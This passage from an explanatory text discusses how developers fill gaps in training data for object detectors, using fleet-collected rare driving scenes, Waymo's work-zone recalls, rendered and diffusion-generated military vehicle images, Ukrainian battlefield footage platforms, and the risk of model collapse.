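The method also needs a group label for every training picture. At three seconds per picture, a person could mark all 20,000 pictures in the truck collection as upright or overturned in about 17 hours. Labelling light, viewing angle, surface and setting as well would take longer and produce far more groups. With the 2,400 combinations in the earlier scheme, the 9,000 box trucks would average fewer than four pictures per group, and one mislabelled picture could determine which group is worst.

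A developer without group labels can instead give more weight to pictures that the network still gets wrong partway through training. This may pick out the overturned trucks, but it will also pick out wrongly labelled pictures, whose labels the network should not learn. Clustering could also suggest groups, although in the tests on Ukrainian footage the clusters mostly reflected which video a picture came from. None of these methods can help with the truck buried in snow, because the training set has no such pictures to reweight.

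## Adding the missing cases with new and synthetic images

A developer who has no pictures of trucks buried in snow has to find, stage or make some to train a detector to recognize them. Companies that run driverless cars are well placed to find rare scenes because their cars film the road all day. Developers who can't photograph what they need, including many who work for armies, can make pictures with 3D software or an image generator.

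### How a driving fleet collects rare scenes

Companies that develop automated driving usually collect missing cases in a repeating cycle. The cars record their trips, and a rule or search program, often called a trigger, picks out unusual moments such as an emergency stop. People label these clips, the developer retrains the model with them, and testers score it on a separate set of similar scenes. The company then installs the new model across the fleet and uses clips of its mistakes in the next round.

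The size of the fleet makes this possible. If 4,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day, together they cover a million miles every two and a half days. At that rate, the fleet would collect 100 examples of an event that occurs once in a million miles in about eight months, while a single car would need more than 2,700 years.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published a dataset of rare events and the rules for selecting them. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted driving logs into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists and debris on the road. Software had already marked the vehicles, people and lanes in the logs, so they could use simple rules to search for situations such as an emergency vehicle blocking the road. They also used Google's Gemini model to search for particular rare objects.

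In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then checked these scenes and kept 30%, or about 0.03% of the original driving. The published dataset has 4,021 clips, about half of them for training.

The 30% is the share of selected scenes that were rare, and it doesn't measure how many rare scenes the search missed. The search probably misses more of the scenes that the labelling software mislabels. For example, if the software labels an overturned truck as a shed, a rule that looks for unusual vehicles won't find it.

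Another way to select scenes is by frequency. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces 1,000 nine-second driving scenes and selects some of them by comparison with an older dataset, nuScenes. The paper ranks the conditions in nuScenes from most to least common and treats everything beyond the first 80% of scenes as rare. Daytime scenes make up 88% of nuScenes, so any night scene counts as rare. This method doesn't require a list of strange events, but it can only count conditions that nuScenes records.

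Waymo's labellers judged driving decisions instead of naming objects. For each clip, they found the moment the danger became visible, picked three possible paths for the next five seconds, and scored each path out of 10. They took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or delay. A model whose path stays close to one of the three gets that path's score. The score falls quickly as the model's path moves further away, but never below 4.

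Training on the rare clips raised a simple model's score from 7.14 to 7.22, a small gain on a scale from 4 to 10. Giving the model images from several cameras added another 0.08, and letting it produce several answers added 0.09. Xu and colleagues ran this comparison mainly to check the scoring method, so it is weak evidence of how much Waymo gains from its own, much larger logs.

### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

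In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists six such events in Phoenix in April, in which the cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

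By 29 June, all the affected cars had new software meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the cars when uncertain. But Waymo's cars entered closed lanes another 11 times between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company reported no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy.

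These counts don't show whether the June update made the error rarer, because that depends on how many work zones the cars passed. But they show that the update left a serious gap, even though Waymo had known about this kind of scene for some time. In 2025, Xu and colleagues published rules for finding road closures due to construction, uniformed people directing traffic, and flooded roads, and Waymo issued recalls over all three in 2026. Work zones differ in their cones, signs, lighting and layout, so a developer can collect many examples and still lack the kind a car encounters next.

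More images also can't correct a bad decision about something the car has recognised. In the flood case, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. A December 2025 recall covered cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. That month, the school district in Austin, Texas, lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* quotes a district official who said two or three more violations followed. Staged scenes are quick to collect, but a parking lot lacks the traffic, children and parked cars of a real bus stop.

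Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but work zones make up too little of all driving to affect this average much.

### Two ways to make a picture

A renderer is a program that calculates what a camera would see in a 3D scene. The developer chooses the vehicle, its pose, the light and the position of the camera. To show an overturned truck, the developer turns the model by 90 degrees. Unlike a rotated photograph, the resulting image shows the chassis and keeps the road level. The scene data already contains the truck's exact position, so nobody has to label the image. But someone has to build or buy a detailed 3D model of every vehicle.

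An image generator doesn't need a 3D model. Most current generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from pictures. They make a new picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time, guided by a text description. A generator can draw a generic armoured vehicle, but it may not accurately draw the details that distinguish a Fennek scout car from a BRDM-2.

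A developer can teach a generator such details with a few photographs by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The method leaves the generator's original weights W unchanged and adds a small correction:

new weights = W + B × A

If W is a 3,000 by 3,000 table, it has nine million numbers. With a rank of 32, B is 3,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 3,000, so training sets only 192,000 numbers, about 2% as many.

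### Eight photographs per vehicle

Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, tested whether such pictures help a detector. The team, from TNO, collected 959 web photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, including tanks, howitzers and trucks. They used either 8 or 24 photographs of each type for training, and worked in six steps:

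1. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each training photograph.
2. For each vehicle type, the researchers tuned a generator called FLUX on the photographs and captions, using LoRA.
3. GPT-4 wrote new captions that described a wider range of scenes.
4. Each tuned generator made 150 pictures from the new captions.
5. Another program drew a box around the vehicle in each picture. The label was the vehicle type for which the researchers had tuned the generator.
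6. The researchers trained a detector on photographs, synthetic images or both, and tested it on 449 other photographs.

They made two other sets of 150 images per type. One came from a renderer. For the other, they extracted the vehicle's outline from each rendered image and used FLUX to fill it in, so the outline set the pose and viewpoint. The table gives the mean average precision over three training runs. A detection counts as correct if its vehicle label is right and its box overlaps the true one by at least 50%.

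| Training images | Score with 8 photographs (%) | Score with 24 photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Edge-guided only | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Photographs and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Photographs and edge-guided | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Photographs and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Photographs, generated and rendered | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Photographs, edge-guided and rendered | 82.7 | 89.3 |

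Generated images added 8.0 points to the score with eight photographs and 2.8 with 24. Edge guidance added another 5.1 points with eight photographs and 2.3 with 24, though the 2.3-point gain may be due to chance, since scores varied by one or two points between runs.

Training on rendered images alone gave a score of only 26.6%, but adding them to eight photographs raised the score by 14.9 points over the photographs alone, more than either kind of generated image did. The rendered images probably supplied the missing viewpoints, while the photographs showed what real vehicles look like. Generated images are still useful to a developer who has no 3D models, unless they are made with edge guidance, which takes its outlines from 3D models.

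Each real photograph helped far more than each synthetic image. Adding 16 photographs per vehicle to the original 8 raised the score by 20.2 points, slightly more than adding 300 synthetic images per vehicle in the best mixture. A developer who can get more photographs should probably do that first and then add synthetic images, which still raised the score from 83.1% to 89.3%.

The experiment also used more real photographs than the table suggests. The researchers used a separate set of ten photographs per vehicle, more than the eight they trained on, to choose the best version of each detector. A developer with only eight photographs in total would have less evidence for that choice.

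The results cover rare classes rather than rare cases within a class, so they don't show whether generated images would help a detector to recognise a burnt-out or overturned howitzer. The test photographs came from the web and mostly show the vehicles close up. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest that FLUX's usual frontal views happen to match these photographs, which may be why edge guidance helped so little with 24 photographs. If so, a test with more unusual views might favour the edge-guided images.

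*OpenLongTail* (2026) applies the same approach to video, generating footage of rare events from several cameras at once to train driving models. Without this extra training, the driving model Alpamayo R1 had a collision rate of 58.8% in simulations of complex junctions, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, and a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, had a rate of 61.1%. These percentages fit a test of only 17 or 18 events, two of them in work zones. Avoiding one more collision in such a small test would lower the rate by almost six points, so only a large improvement would be convincing.

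### Battlefield footage from Ukraine

Armies with access to Ukraine's footage depend less on synthetic images. Avengers Labs, a platform run by Ukraine's defence ministry, has about five million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the army's battle management system. Companies need a licence to train models on them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists the main conditions, which exclude firms that are under sanctions, do business in Russia or have owners or managers with ties to it.

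In August 2026, Britain signed an agreement that made it the first foreign country with access to the platform (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Ukraine had announced a similar data-sharing partnership with Germany in April. Britain's defence ministry then invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data. Ukraine removes identifying details, delays the data's release to protect its soldiers, and doesn't let the companies download it, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). A Danish military AI centre also gained access in November, but Teige's *Danish Military Joins Ukraine’s AI Lab* doesn't give the terms.

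Ukrainian companies have a second source, the Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. The Dataroom began with ordinary and thermal images of attack drones, and more than 100 companies now use it. Outside these government platforms, the American company Enabled Intelligence offers half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video through its own library, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026). One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to see it all, so developers need some kind of automatic search to find the rare scenes, and that search has the same weakness as Waymo's.

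There is little public evidence of how much the footage improves recognition. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry gives no test method or false alarm rate. An accurate detection rate requires knowing how many targets were present, including any that both people and software missed. If testers count only the targets that people found, they leave out well-camouflaged vehicles and the figure is too high.

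A better test would train the same model with and without the footage, then run both versions on later video from a unit that had supplied no training data. It would also score disguised and damaged vehicles separately. Project Maven recovered after engineers retrained it on pictures of Russian tanks, which suggests that the footage would help but doesn't show how much.

The five million frames also show far fewer than five million separate scenes. They come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. If there were 50,000 flights, each would have supplied 100 frames on average.

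The delay in releasing the data makes the data less useful against an opponent who keeps changing disguises. In the earlier example of an army that repaints its trucks every 30 days, a developer who retrains the detector within four days gets an average accuracy of 85%. If the developer first has to wait 14 days for the pictures, the average falls to 50%. Ukrainian developers may get the footage sooner. A two-week delay matters much less for a foreign army that wants a general tank detector.

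Foreign users may also face scenes unlike those in the Ukrainian images. British officials expect the first technology from their partnership to protect a military base from protesters and spies. If it relies on those images, it will have to recognise civilians at a fence after training on soldiers and vehicles on a battlefield.

### Gaps in synthetic images

Image generators have distribution gaps of their own because they also learn from existing pictures. Fokkinga and colleagues asked FLUX for a Boxer armoured vehicle partly hidden behind boulders, but the picture didn't match the requested view or cover. Many other pictures also defaulted to a view from the front or slightly to one side. A developer who asks for 150 overturned trucks might therefore get many upright ones and, if nobody checks the pictures, may wrongly believe that the gap is closed.

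The automatic labels can also be wrong. In the TNO experiment, every picture from the Fennek generator got the label "Fennek", whether or not the vehicle looked like one. The researchers inspected the pictures and found that the boxes fitted the vehicles well, but a well-fitted box can still contain a vehicle with the wrong number of wheels. Such errors matter most for rare vehicles, since there are few real photographs to correct them.

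A renderer can show an object in any pose, but a network trained on pictures of one 3D model learns mostly about that model, as in Alcorn and colleagues' retraining experiment. The developer of the truck detector would therefore need many 3D models of trucks, with different loads, paint and damage.

Synthetic images can also create new shortcuts. Rendered pictures often have cleaner surfaces and less camera noise than photographs. If all the rendered pictures in the truck detector's collection show trucks, the network can learn that a rendered look means "truck", which doesn't help it recognize a real overturned truck in a photograph. Rendering sheds and empty roads in the same style would remove this clue.

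FLUX's edge-guided pictures had a similar flaw. The outlines covered only the vehicle, so the vehicle and the background sometimes differed in sharpness. Fokkinga and colleagues think this did no harm in their test, where most vehicles were large and easy to find, but could matter for small or distant ones.

The ratio of photographs to synthetic images also needs care. With eight photographs and 150 synthetic images per vehicle, photographs would make up only 5% of the training set without repetition. The researchers repeated the photographs, a form of resampling, so that each source contributed about equally. With one synthetic source, each photograph appeared about 19 times as often as each synthetic image. The researchers did not compare different ratios, so a better one may exist.

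### Training generators on their own pictures

Generated pictures are now common online, and developers may collect them to train the next generator. This can remove rare content even if every generator copies its training data perfectly. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows an overturned truck, and a developer draws 1,000 pictures from the first generator to train the second. The chance that none of them shows an overturned truck is

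0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If the second generator's training pictures include no overturned trucks, it can't produce any for the next round. If the developer keeps training each new generator on 1,000 pictures from the last one, the chance that overturned trucks have disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A kind of scene that starts with 100 pictures in 1,000 has almost no chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

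Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They showed that models trained repeatedly on generated data first lose the rare parts of the original distribution and later produce much less varied output. Real generators also make errors and often favour typical pictures, as FLUX did with frontal views, so they can lose rare scenes faster than by chance alone. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round of a language-model experiment, performance declined only slightly.

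Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers seldom throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model, they compared replacing the data in each round with adding new data to the old. The error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when the data were replaced, but never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first-round error when new data were added. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) proved, however, that in a similar kind of model, even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a larger training set from reducing the error further.

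Keeping the old photographs keeps a rare case in the collection, but its share can still shrink. For example, a collection might start with one overturned truck per 1,000 pictures. If it grows to ten times its original size over nine equal rounds, and all the new pictures show upright trucks, the share falls to one in 10,000, though the average error might hardly change.

None of this is a reason to avoid the TNO method, which uses a single round of generation and mixed training sets that are a third to a half real photographs. Developers who plan to repeat it should keep the real photographs, label the synthetic images, and count the rare cases after each round.

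### Cases that nobody has listed

Renderers are good at filling in missing combinations, because snow at night is no harder to render than snow by day. A camera might take years to record all 2,400 combinations in the earlier scheme for describing trucks, but a renderer can make ten pictures of each, or 24,000 per truck type.

However, the renderer can't add a condition that isn't on the list. Before 2022, a developer might have listed mud, smoke and camouflage nets for tanks, but probably not a metal shell that hides the turret. A developer could use a language model to generate stranger conditions, and some might be useful. But there is no limit to how many it could generate, and the developer would still have to guess which were worth training on.

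Cameras in the field can record cases that nobody anticipated, provided the recording trigger doesn't depend on a list of objects. For example, a rule that saves footage of every emergency stop would capture a car braking for an object its software has no category for. But the rule only captures objects that the car encounters and brakes for, so it would miss a car driving into a closed lane without braking.
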